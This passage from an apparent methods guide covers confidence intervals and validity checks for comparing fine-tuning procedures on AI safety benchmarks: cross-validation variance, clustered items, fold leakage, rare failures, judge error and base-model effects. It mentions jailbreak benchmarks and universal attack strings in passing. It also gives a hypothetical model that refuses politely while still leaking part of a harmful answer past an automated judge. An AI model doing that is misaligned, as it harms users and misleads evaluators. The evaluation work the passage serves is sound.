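Nadeau and Bengio's conservative Z estimates the difference at the full training size and uses half-size data only for the variance. The team first averages the differences from, say, ten random splits into 900 training and 100 test items. It then divides the 1,000 items into two halves and repeats the procedure inside each half, with 400 items for training and 100 for testing. The two averages share no items, so half their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a study with 500 items. The team averages this estimate over several random divisions into halves, takes the square root as its standard error and multiplies by 1.96.

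The method is conservative because a study's result varies more with 500 items than with 1,000. If only the choice of test items mattered, the interval would be about 21% too wide with ten splits and up to 41% too wide with many splits. In the example, the interval would be about 3 ± 4.1, almost the same as the corrected interval. But with ten divisions into halves, the method requires training each procedure 210 times, or 420 fine-tuning runs in total.

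Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators*, proved that an unbiased variance estimate exists if the team has at least twice as many items as it uses for training, plus two. The variance is the expected square of the estimate minus μ², the square of the true difference. The team can estimate μ² without bias by multiplying two independent measurements of μ, each with its own training set and at least one test item of its own. Ordinary cross-validation does not provide two such measurements. With 1,000 items, the team could therefore train on at most 499. The proof covers the average over all possible splits, which a team would have to approximate with a large number of splits. It also assumes that training involves no randomness, which is usually untrue of fine-tuning.

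A method from Austern and Zhou has a large-sample guarantee for the expected score itself. The team runs cross-validation on half of its items, then reruns it once for each of those items, with that item replaced by one from the other half. The changes in the result show how much each item contributes to the variance, as training data or as test data. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues found in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (2024) that the published formula lacked a scaling factor, which made the intervals about 1.4 times too wide. Even with the correction, the method would take 5,020 trainings per procedure in the example, and its guarantee requires strict stability conditions.

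### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues estimate how far a cross-validation result typically lies from the truth by checking it against a fold that played no part in it. For the error of a single procedure and ten folds, one round has four steps:

1. Leave out one fold, run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 900 items, and record the average error.
2. Train one model on all 900 items and record its average error on the fold left out.
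3. Square the gap between the two averages, and subtract the variance of the individual errors in the left-out fold divided by 100.
4. Repeat this for the other nine folds and average the ten results.

The two averages differ partly because the cross-validation estimate differs from the model's true error and partly because 100 test items measure that error imprecisely. The subtraction removes the second part, leaving an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation with 900 items. Bates and colleagues multiply this estimate by 0.9 to adapt it to 1,000 items. They average over 200 random divisions into folds because a single round is very noisy. They also correct the centre of the interval for the bias from smaller training sets.

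In tests on three kinds of high-dimensional classification data, with 90 or 200 observations and 1,000 features, naive intervals that should have missed the expected error 10% of the time missed it 22% to 31% of the time. Nested cross-validation intervals missed it 10% to 16% of the time and were 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide. In ordinary linear regression with 20 features, the naive interval had poor coverage until there were about 400 observations, while the nested interval covered well or slightly too often at every sample size.

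Bates and colleagues designed their interval to cover the error of the model trained on all the data because they knew of no similar way to estimate the mean squared error around the expected score. In their simulations, the intervals covered the model's error and the expected score about equally well.

The same steps work for a comparison if the team replaces each error with the difference between A and B on that item. The reasoning requires only that the left-out fold give an unbiased estimate of the models' true lead. But Bates and colleagues did not test comparisons, and the method takes too much computing for most fine-tuning. One round takes 100 trainings per procedure, so 200 rounds for A and B take 40,000. Some of these trainings leave out the same two folds and therefore use the same data, so reusing those models would reduce the total to 22,000. A probe that trains in a second would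 need only a few hours.

### Separate training sets and one test set

With enough data, a team can avoid overlap between training sets. Suppose it has 6,500 items, sets aside 2,000 for testing and divides the rest into five training sets of 900. It fine-tunes A and B once on each training set, ten runs in all, and scores all ten models on the test items.

The five differences are not fully independent, because all of them use the same test items. A t-test on the five numbers would include luck in the training data and seeds but miss luck in the test items. The standard error therefore needs two terms:

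√(S_T² / 5 + S_I² / 2000)

Here S_T is the standard deviation of the five differences, and S_I is the standard deviation over items after averaging each item's difference over the five pairs of models. If S_T were 1.5 points and S_I were 30 points, the two terms would be equal and the standard error would be 0.95 points. With the multiplier for four degrees of freedom, 2.776, which is a cautious choice, the interval would extend 2.6 points either way. The formula slightly overstates the variance because both terms include chance variation specific to one item and one pair of models.

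This design needs the fewest assumptions of any in this section, but it requires 6.5 times as many items. Without them, the team would have to use smaller training sets. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a correct t-test on completely separate sets would have very little power in most studies.

### A benchmark of thirteen methods

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing an interval for one model's error. They used 19 sources of tabular data, 18 of them simulated, and drew 500 data sets for most combinations of source, size and learning algorithm. The data sets had between 100 and 10,000 observations. They used another 100,000 observations from each source to determine the true errors, so they could count how often each interval covered them. They first tested every method on linear models, decision trees and random forests, then planned to try the better ones on neural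 networks and other harder cases.

To pass the first stage, a method needed average coverage of at least 85% for its nominal 95% intervals and a median width of at most about twice the ideal.

- Nested cross-validation and conservative Z had very accurate coverage with 100 and 500 observations, and their intervals were only slightly too wide. Bates and colleagues had expected methods like conservative Z to be far too cautious.
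- The 5×2 interval passed the initial thresholds but did noticeably worse than the others. For random forests, coverage was about 90% in small data sets and fell sharply as they grew, because each model trained on only half of the data. For the other algorithms, coverage settled near 95% only from about 5,000 observations.
- The item-based naive interval remained in the comparison for ordinary k-fold cross-validation, but the researchers dropped its leave-one-out version, which did worse on small data sets.
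- A single split with 90% for training gave reliable coverage but much wider intervals than the item-based and corrected ones. In the running example, testing on one fold of 100 items would give 3 ± 7.8 points.

Each method's intervals covered the fitted model's error about as often as the expected error. That is reassuring for a team unsure which of the two its interval describes, but the figures are averages over many data sets and can hide bad cases. Every method did so badly on three data sources, which had extreme outliers or strongly correlated features, that the researchers analysed those sources separately. Coverage there improved considerably with a loss that limits the influence of outliers, as scoring each answer right or wrong already does.

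The benchmark also covers the errors of individual models, not the differences between them, so its evidence for the item-based interval does not apply to a comparison of two similar fine-tuning methods, which may lack relative stability.

### What no test can do without assumptions

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, asked whether a better method was possible. They considered any test that treats the training procedures as black boxes. Such a test may run the procedures any number of times, on subsets of the data or on synthetic data, but may not use knowledge of how they work. They required the test's false positive rate to be at most α for every pair of procedures and every data distribution.

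Let n be the number of items available and m the number used for one training. If A's true lead is Δ, and Δ_max is the largest lead that any model could have over any other, then apart from a small term that vanishes as n grows,

power ≤ α · (1 + Δ / Δ_max)^(n/m)

In the example, n/m is only 1.11. For a one-sided test at the 5% level and a true lead of 3 points, the full formula gives a power of at most 5.3%, barely above the 5% from rejecting at random. Even the largest possible lead would be detected only about 11% of the time. To reach 80% power for a 3-point lead, the team would need at least 84,000 items, more than 90 times the training size.

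The limit arises because a rare kind of training item can change which procedure is better on average without appearing in the sample. Suppose A usually leads by 3 points, but B leads by the largest possible margin whenever the training set contains such an item. If about 2.9% of training sets of 900 contained one, the two procedures would be equally good on average. A sample of 1,000 items would contain none of them 97% of the time, and the results would then look the same as if A were better. A test that reliably avoids declaring A the winner in this situation can therefore rarely do so even when A is better. More computing does not help, because it cannot identify an item missing from the sample among practically unlimited possibilities.

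Useful tests assume that such disasters either do not happen or happen often enough to show up in the data. For instance, a t-test on about 13 independent batches of 1,000 items would detect a 3-point lead 80% of the time if the batch results varied as much as the folds in the example. It needs far fewer than 84,000 items because it assumes that the results are roughly normal. That assumption is worth checking in safety work, where a rare training failure may matter more than a small average gain.

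Assuming moderate stability does not remove the limit. With 900 training items, it still holds if the team assumes only that removing one of them changes a procedure's result on at most one test item in 450, on average. The limit disappears only for much more stable procedures, whose true scores barely depend on the training data. In that case, comparing one trained model from each procedure already answers the question. (The stability theorem for k-fold test error is unaffected, since it has a different target.)

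### Comparing a procedure with itself

A team can test part of its method on its own data by running the full comparison between procedure A and itself, with different random seeds for the two copies, and computing the interval exactly as in the real study. The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero in about 5% of repetitions. If training involves no randomness, the team can give the two copies different random folds and pair the results by item.

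Kaplan applies the same idea to finished models in a "null test", where two independent samples of responses from one model should show no difference. For training procedures, each copy has to go through the whole process, including any choice among checkpoints.

One repetition gives almost no information about a false positive rate. Even if the true rate were 15%, ten repetitions would produce no false positives about a fifth of the time. The team should decide in advance how many false positives will count as an alarm.

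| Repetitions | Alarm if zero is excluded at least | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 5% | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 times | 1.6% | 35% |
| 52 | 6 times | 4.5% | 81% |
| 100 | 10 times | 2.8% | 94% |

About 50 repetitions are therefore enough to tell 5% from 15% fairly reliably. With ten folds, that requires about 1,000 fine-tuning runs. A team can reduce the number of runs by pairing the same trained models in several ways, but the repetitions are then no longer independent and provide less information than the table indicates. A team can also run the check on a smaller base model if its training varies similarly from seed to seed.

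The check can expose programming errors, a multiplier that is too small for the number of folds, or a selection step that favours one side. It can also show that the item-based interval is too narrow because a random seed shifts many responses at once. How often the interval should exclude zero depends on which interval is used. The corrected t-interval with ten results should exclude zero only about 1% of the time here, so a rate of 5% would be a warning sign.

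The check cannot detect an error that all repetitions on the same items share. As in Eve and colleagues' check, luck in the choice of items cancels between the two copies, so the between-fold covariance is zero by design. The naive interval can therefore pass the check with a false positive rate of 5% and still have a rate of 15% when comparing A with B.

To detect shared errors, the items must change too. Bates and colleagues did this with real data by repeatedly drawing a small sample from a large data set, computing the interval from the sample and using the remaining observations to measure the true error. A safety team with a related pool of, say, 20,000 labelled prompts could draw 1,000 at a time, run the real comparison of A and B, and measure A's lead over B on the other 19,000. The average of these leads approximates the difference in expected score, and the team can count how often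 its intervals miss that average. This takes about as many repetitions as before.

The following table compares the methods for the running example. The number of runs includes both procedures.

| Method | Target: difference in … | Training runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based naive, ten folds | k-fold test error | 20 | Requires a stable comparison |
| Fold-based naive, ten folds | expected score | 20 | Too narrow if folds are positively correlated |
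| Corrected t, ten splits | expected score | 20 | Assumes a correlation; often misses real differences |
| 5×2 t-test | expected score with 500 training items | 20 | Result depends on which half comes first |
| 5×2 F test | expected score with 500 training items | 20 | Small training sets; approximate distribution |
| Conservative Z | expected score | 420 | Usually wider than necessary |
| Replace-one cross-validation | expected score | about 10,000 | Cost; strict stability conditions |
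| Nested cross-validation | score of the models trained on all items | 22,000 to 40,000 | Cost; little evidence for comparisons |
| Single split, 900 and 100 items | score of the two models trained | 2 | About three times as wide as the item-based interval |
| Five training sets, one test set | expected score | 10 | Needs 6,500 items |

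## When benchmark items are not independent

All the intervals so far treat the team's 1,000 items as independent draws, but benchmark writers rarely produce items independently. They fill in templates, paraphrase one question several times, or put the same jailbreak in front of many requests. This produces clusters of similar items, and a model that mishandles one item in a cluster is likely to mishandle the others.

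Clusters cause two problems. A thousand clustered items contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones, so the usual standard error is too small. Also, when a cluster is split between the training and test folds, the models are tested on items much like the ones they trained on, which changes their scores. Widening the interval can account for the lost information but can't correct the scores.

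### Where clusters come from

Some benchmarks contain many near-copies. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. More than 45% of the requests had a similarity score of at least 0.95 with another request. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer near-copies, with 16% of its requests duplicated at that threshold, compared with 3.5% in its comparison sample. These counts suggest that benchmark items may not be independent, but they do not measure how strongly the results on similar items vary together.

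Other benchmarks have clusters by design. Two of Kaplan's test sets each consist of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors go along with students' mistakes, has 3,240 test cases from 360 "trap families", or nine per family. In the data of *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a study of models that judge whether a response is harmful, the same question appears up to 16 times because 16 models answered it, and it appears again under different attack techniques.

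Repeated responses to one prompt can form the tightest clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 6,750 responses to 225 short scenarios, or 30 per scenario. Treating the responses as independent would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30, so the repeats added almost no information about new scenarios.

Using a single jailbreak on every item in a test can also make the results dependent. As *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) explains, AdvBench's attacker looks for one string that works on as many of the 520 requests as possible. If a team tests A and B with one such string, the interval covers A's lead under that attack, but the team has a sample of only one attack for a claim about jailbreaks in general. If A's lead varied between attacks with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of its estimated average lead across attacks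 would be at least 5 points with one attack and 2.2 with five, however many requests the team used.

Whether a shared harm category counts as a cluster depends on the claim. HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, has 30 in each of 11 categories. If the claim is about those 11 categories, every repetition of the study would include all of them, so differences between categories add no uncertainty. If the categories stand for harm in general, they are 11 clusters of 30 requests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on a mathematics benchmark with 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals for a model's score had 58% coverage when each sample came from only 12 of the combinations, and 99% when the mix was held fixed.

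### The effective number of items

Suppose that the team's 1,000 items come from 100 templates with 10 items each. Write m for the number of items per cluster and ρ for the within-cluster correlation, which here means the correlation between the differences dᵢ of two items from the same template. Each item is correlated with m − 1 others, so the variance of the mean is

Var(d) = (σ² / n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

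Survey researchers call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of items. With a within-cluster correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 · 0.2, or 2.8, so the 1,000 items are equivalent to about 357 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, or 1.67, from 1.26 to 2.11 points, and the item-based interval becomes about −1.1 to 7.1 points. The interval would include zero even with a correlation of just over 0.05.

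If the team knows which item belongs to which template, it does not need to estimate ρ. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences:

SE = (1/n) · √[ Σ_c ( Σ (dᵢ − d) )² ], with the inner sum over the items in cluster c

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares each sum. If the deviations in a cluster tend to have the same sign, their sum is larger and the standard error grows. With clusters of equal size, the result is almost the same as treating the 100 template averages as the data. In the example, these averages would have a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 12.6 if the items were independent.

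Writing more items for the same templates helps little. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would stay above about 1.8 points however many items the team added to its 100 templates. Spreading the same 1,000 items over 500 templates would give a design effect of 1.2 and an interval from about 0.3 to 5.7 points.

The effect of clustering on standard errors varies widely between benchmarks. In 2024, Miller found clustered standard errors up to three times the naive ones on tests of reading and mathematics. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions generated from rules, has a within-rule correlation of about 0.9, so its thousands of questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the correlation of paired differences on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 14 subjects, for nine pairs of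 closely ranked models.

| Source and benchmark | Cluster | Items per cluster | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller: RACE-H, one model's score | reading passage | about 3 | 1.10 |
| Miller: MGSM, one model's score | question in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 |
| Miller: DROP, one model's score | reading passage | about 16 | 3.05 |
| *DiagnosticIQ*, one model's score | rule | about 45 | about 6 |
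| *Resolution Diagnostics*: MMLU-Pro, difference, median pair | subject | about 859 | 1.4 |
| *Resolution Diagnostics*: MMLU-Pro, difference, worst pair | subject | about 859 | 5.6 |

The median correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.001, but with hundreds of items per subject even that nearly doubled the variance. Most of the other figures probably overstate the problem for a comparison, because pairing removes the effect of a template that is hard for both A and B. Pairing does not help when one model is better on particular templates, as in the worst MMLU-Pro pair, whose gap came mainly from specific subjects. The team should therefore compute the correlation from the differences between A and B in its own data rather than from either model's score.

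### Leakage between folds

Dividing clustered items at random also puts members of the same cluster on both sides of the split. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of computer hardware, defines a leakage rate for this:

L = test items with a cluster mate in the training data / all test items

A random split of the photographs had a leakage rate of 0.75. In the running example the rate would be almost 1, because each item shares its template with nine others, and on average about eight of those are in the training folds. Even with two items per template, the rate would be 0.9.

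Leakage between training and test data can produce excellent scores even when there is nothing to learn. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an AUROC close to the maximum of 1.0 for a probe in control conditions designed to be uninformative. Short or templated responses produced identical activations, and ordinary folds put copies in both the training and test data, so the probe only had to match them. Keeping identical activations in the same fold removed the leak.

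The problem also occurs in established collections. According to *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), 41 of the 128 data sets in a standard time series archive have test data that are not independent of the training data. In one of them, 37% of the test cases are exact copies of training cases.

Leakage cancels in the difference only if it raises A's and B's scores equally, and a method that fits its training data more closely usually gains more from it. Suppose A and B would score the same on new templates, but leakage adds 6 points to A's score and 3 to B's. Even the clustered interval is then centred on 3 instead of zero. Collecting more items per template would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

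Random folds measure performance on new variants of familiar templates, but the team usually wants to know about unfamiliar requests. Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, treat error on data from a new source as a separate quantity to estimate. In one of their examples, three sources have different averages, and the model predicts each new value using the mean of its training data. If neighbouring sources' averages are two standard deviations apart, random three-fold cross-validation gives a mean squared error of about 4. Training on two whole sources and testing on the third gives about 7. Their definition, which trains on one source at a time, gives about 9.

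### Folds that keep clusters whole

Assigning whole clusters to folds prevents this leakage. In the example, each fold would get 10 complete templates instead of 100 separate items, and no model would be tested on a template it had trained on. The team should also balance harmful and benign items between folds as far as the clusters allow. *Do Encoders Suffice?* did both, grouping its five folds by question and keeping the share of harmful responses similar in each.

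The hard part is deciding which items belong together. If the benchmark does not record its templates, the team can group items by text similarity. *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's paper, groups texts whose sets of five-character sequences overlap by at least 80%. It then compares the scores from ordinary and grouped folds to estimate the leakage. This estimate covers only leakage between texts that the similarity measure matches, and this measure would miss a paraphrase in entirely different words. The difference in scores is also noisy because the two sets of folds require separate training runs.

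The threshold matters too, as the AdvBench counts show. A strict threshold leaves similar items in different folds, while a loose one can link items in a chain until most of the benchmark is one cluster. *E-Waste-Bench* avoids chains by requiring every member of a cluster to resemble the same central image. A team could try two or three thresholds and see whether A's lead changes.

Clusters can themselves share a source. Qiu studied GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates at three levels of difficulty. Qiu first divided the templates within each level into a small pilot set and a larger test set, but most of the original questions behind the pilot set also appeared in the test set through templates at other levels. Qiu therefore divided the data again by original question. A safety team that rewrites a seed request as a plain question, a role-play and a coding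 task should keep all three versions in the same fold.

Keeping each cluster within a single fold also changes the fold-based interval. With random folds, the same templates influence all ten differences, so their standard deviation would stay near 4 points even though the design effect is 2.8. The naive interval again omits the covariance between folds. With grouped folds, each fold tests different templates, and the standard deviation would rise to about 6.7. If the lead stayed at 3 points, the fold-based interval would be about −1.8 to 7.8. The corrected resampled t-test would give a wider interval, −3.9 to 9.9, because it also accounts for the overlap between training sets, which grouping does not remove.

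The clustered item-based interval still covers only the difference in k-fold test error. It is valid only if the comparison is stable when one of the 90 training templates changes, which is a stricter requirement than being stable when one of 900 items changes.

### When there are few clusters

A clustered standard error needs enough clusters to show how much they vary. Qiu tested this by repeatedly drawing 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from fewer and fewer templates and computing 95% confidence intervals for one model's score.

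| Problems drawn as | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about the same width throughout, while the score's real spread more than tripled. Resampling whole clusters, which Chandrahas's software library supports, worked well with 50 templates but not with 10. On a coding benchmark, coverage fell to 53% when the tasks came from two software projects and to zero when they came from one.

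With few clusters, the team should at least replace 1.96 with the t quantile for the number of clusters minus one. If its 1,000 items came from only 10 templates with the same correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 20.8 and the interval 3 ± 13 points. Such a benchmark could not reliably detect a 3-point lead, whichever formula the team used.

Sometimes the correlation can come from other data. Qiu estimated it from separate questions or earlier models' results and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals covered a model's accuracy between 93% and 98% of the time on the clustered samples. Qiu recommends at least 15 separate sources for a pilot study. The method did worse when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage of 76% for 10 templates. It may also do worse on safety tests that count a jailbreak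 as successful if any of several attempts works. For a comparison of two models, the correlation should come from differences between similar pairs of models, because it varied so much between pairs on MMLU-Pro.

A statistical model with a term for each cluster is another option, but it can fail without an obvious warning. Mandujano Reyes found that such a model sometimes estimated zero variation between clusters in simulated data that did have clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which clustered standard errors gave too little coverage in small samples, while a Bayesian model with clusters had the right coverage. The Bayesian model had an advantage because it made the same assumptions used to generate the data.

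### Failures too rare for the folds

In the running example, A and B disagree on 160 items, enough for a normal approximation if the items are independent. On a benchmark of serious harms, they may disagree on only a handful. Suppose A complies with none of 1,000 harmful requests and B complies with five. At least half of the ten folds contain no failures. The item-based interval for B's extra failures runs from 0.06 to 0.94 percentage points, which excludes zero. But if A and B were equally safe, each of the five disagreements would be as likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way 6% of the time, so the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level. The smallest number of disagreements that can reach significance is six, and only if all six go the same way.

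For such data the team should use the exact version of McNemar's test, which does this calculation directly. Chandrahas's library switches to it when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. But if all five failures came from one template, even the exact test would count one event five times.

When neither model fails, both naive intervals shrink to zero width, as if the team knew the difference exactly. Bowyer and colleagues point out the same fault in intervals for a single score and recommend either the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width, or a simple Bayesian one. Normal intervals were slightly too narrow even in less extreme cases. Averaged over models of all abilities, nominal 95% intervals from 100 independent items contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

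If a model has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 items that limit is 0.3%, but with a design effect of 2.8 it would be 0.8%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result should change someone's opinion. A clean result on 520 independent prompts reduces the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% to about a fourteenth of their previous value, but it reduces the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% only to 0.77 of it. For any rate below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as high. Better attacks can be more informative than additional prompts. In Kaur's illustration, one trial of an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary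 prompts.

### Errors that every item shares

Most safety benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes can affect all items at once. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and differences between items accounted for 20.8%. Adding items reduces only the variance that comes from differences between items.

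In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for variation across judges and prompt wordings, so the corrected intervals would be 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide. Kaplan cites a figure of 40 to 60% for the same work. In another data set, the coverage of naive intervals based on one judge and one prompt wording fell to 78% as the number of comparisons grew to 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around that judge's opinion. The corrected intervals suit a claim about what judges in general would conclude, but they are too wide for a claim about one fixed panel.

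Much of the judge's error can cancel when two models are compared. If the judge is too strict with both A and B, the difference is roughly right, as Kaplan argues, unless the models differ in a way the judge fails to detect. Suppose A has learned to refuse politely while still giving part of a harmful answer, and the judge accepts this. If that happens on 2% of items, A's measured lead of 3 points is a true lead of only 1. The error is the same in every fold, so neither the spread between folds nor a clustered standard error reveals it.

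Asking the same judge again does not help much. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated judgments of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The team would learn more from a different kind of judge, and from people who read the responses without knowing which model wrote them. They could start with the 160 items on which A and B disagree, then check a random sample of the rest for differences that the judge missed.

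### Which prompts a benchmark can stand for

Even a correctly clustered interval applies only to the population from which the items came. Miller's formulas assume a random sample of questions, but nobody drew one for a hand-written benchmark. The most defensible population is the set of prompts that the same writers could have produced with the same instructions and methods. An interval for that population provides little information about how the two models differ on the requests that users will send.

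According to Kaur, a conclusion about deployment requires a large enough sample, test prompts that represent those the model will receive, and good results that reflect a general tendency rather than familiarity with the test's particular form. Adding more items from the same writers does not meet the last two requirements. For example, Messing notes that a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech can yield a precise estimate that leaves out part of the problem.

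If every item in a benchmark opens with the same instruction, the confidence interval applies only to that wording. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) found that rephrasing simple tasks in equivalent ways could change GPT-4's success rate by far more than sampling error would explain. Varying the instruction across items and treating each version as a source of variation would support a broader claim.

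The mix of items also affects the difference. If A leads B by 6 points on harmful requests and scores the same on benign ones, a benchmark with equal numbers of each gives the example's 3-point lead. If only 1 in 100 requests in actual use is harmful, A's overall lead is 0.06 points. The team can reweight its results if it knows the proportions in use, but for a safety decision it should report the two differences separately, each with its own interval.

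## When fine-tuning runs break the assumptions

Fine-tuning a language model breaks two assumptions of cross-validation theory. The theory assumes that the learner starts from scratch in every fold and that the same training items always produce the same model. All twenty runs in the example start from one base model, whose pretraining data may have included the benchmark. Each run also depends on a random seed, which sets the order of the training items and the starting values of any new parameters. Bayle and colleagues treat the loss as a non-random function of the training set, so their conditions do not cover the seed.

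Using a new seed for each run does not by itself invalidate the interval. The seeds are independent of the items, so the noise they add to each fold difference correctly increases the spread between folds. The stability assumption is harder to defend, because replacing one training item may change a fine-tuned model about as much as a new seed does. The interval can still be roughly right if these changes are haphazard, because they then add little covariance between items. Components that all folds share are a bigger problem for the interval.

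### What all ten folds have in common

Suppose A's lead over B depends on the base model, and that its standard deviation from one base model to another is 1.5 points. The team uses only one base model. Whatever that model adds to the lead, it adds in all ten folds. Like luck in drawing the items, this shared component moves the mean but never appears in the spread between folds. The true variance of the mean is

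Var(D) = 4²/10 + 1.5² = 1.6 + 2.25 = 3.85

The standard error is therefore 1.96 points instead of 1.26, and the fold-based interval becomes 3 ± 4.4, or about −1.4 to 7.4. Repeating the cross-validation would reduce only the 1.26-point component, so the standard error could never fall below 1.5 points. The corrected resampled t-test also omits the base model's component, and including it would raise that test's standard error from 1.84 to 2.37 points.

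The same arithmetic applies to any choice a team makes once and keeps for all its runs, such as a learning rate or a fixed seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, derived the general formula and measured its effects on five tasks, two of which used the language model BERT. When only the initial weights varied, 100 runs estimated a procedure's performance no better than about two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning of the settings. When everything except the tuning varied, 100 runs did as well as between 2 and 100 fully varied runs, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 when the tuning varied too.

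They advise varying as many of these choices as possible, which often requires no extra resources. If the team had ten comparable base models, it could use a different one in each fold. The variance of a fold difference would rise from 16 to 18.25 squared points, and the standard error would rise to only 1.35 points. The naive interval would then account for the base model's effect, because that effect would differ between folds.

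### Which claims can take the base model as given

The claim that fine-tuning a particular base model with A makes it safer than fine-tuning it with B is conditional on that base model. A company needs this kind of claim once it has chosen its base model. Every repetition of the study would use the same base model, so the base model's effect on the difference between A and B is part of the quantity being estimated and adds no uncertainty. Claims that A is the better method in general, or that it will still be better on the next version of the base model, cannot be conditional in this way.

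The size of the missing component depends on how much base models differ. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 one-billion-parameter base models, which came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data sets. They trained each base model with two different safety-training seeds and measured how often the 150 final models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, but they suggest that luck in pretraining matters at least as much as luck in fine-tuning.

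Estimating the average for a pretraining data set from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using one model from each of three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99 points. If the same proportions hold for these errors, repeating the safety training on a single base model could never reduce the error below about 2.7 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining data sets using one model for each, the ranking was the opposite of the ranking by full averages in 23.4% of cases.

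These figures overstate the problem for the running example, because they describe one procedure's score rather than the difference between two. A base model that refuses readily raises the scores of both A and B, and this shared increase cancels in the difference. But the base model can also change the difference itself by a large amount. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the text at the end of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the branches were closely matched in refusal, capability and instruction following. Both then received identical preference training, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others. On average over three seeds, one branch lost far more of its refusals than the other.

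*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models. On a ten-point alignment scale, insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 3.06 points more than secure code did with one seed, and by 4.42 points more with another. For Qwen3-235B, the difference was just over one point with both seeds. Most of the smaller models showed no significant difference with either seed. Even a narrow confidence interval from DeepSeek-V3.1 alone would have been of little use for estimating the difference in the other models.

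With two or three base models, the team should report A's lead on each one separately. A standard deviation computed from three leads is too imprecise to use in a formula, because its 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

### When the base model has seen the benchmark

The base model may have seen held-out items during pretraining, because developers collect pretraining text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. If it has learned some of the prompts, or how people expect a model to respond to them, those items are no longer new. This affects all folds alike, so the spread between folds does not reveal it. As with leakage between folds, the effect cancels only if it changes A's and B's scores equally. If A changes fewer parameters and so preserves more of what the base model learned, part of its lead will disappear on new prompts.

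Later training stages can also expose a model to test items. Chang and colleagues found some of their benchmark prompts in the public data they used for safety training and removed those prompts from the test. The overlap arose because the dataset's makers had collected jailbreaks online. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish model, describes training examples that used the exact questions of one test. A separate refusal test reused the request template from the safety training data. Searching for matching text catches such copies but can miss paraphrases and translations.

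A more direct check is to write new items after the base model's training cutoff and score all twenty models on them. With 300 new items, however, the team could reliably detect only a drop of about 7 points or more in A's lead. Writing enough new items to replace the old result is therefore better than using a few to check it.

### How much safety scores vary between seeds

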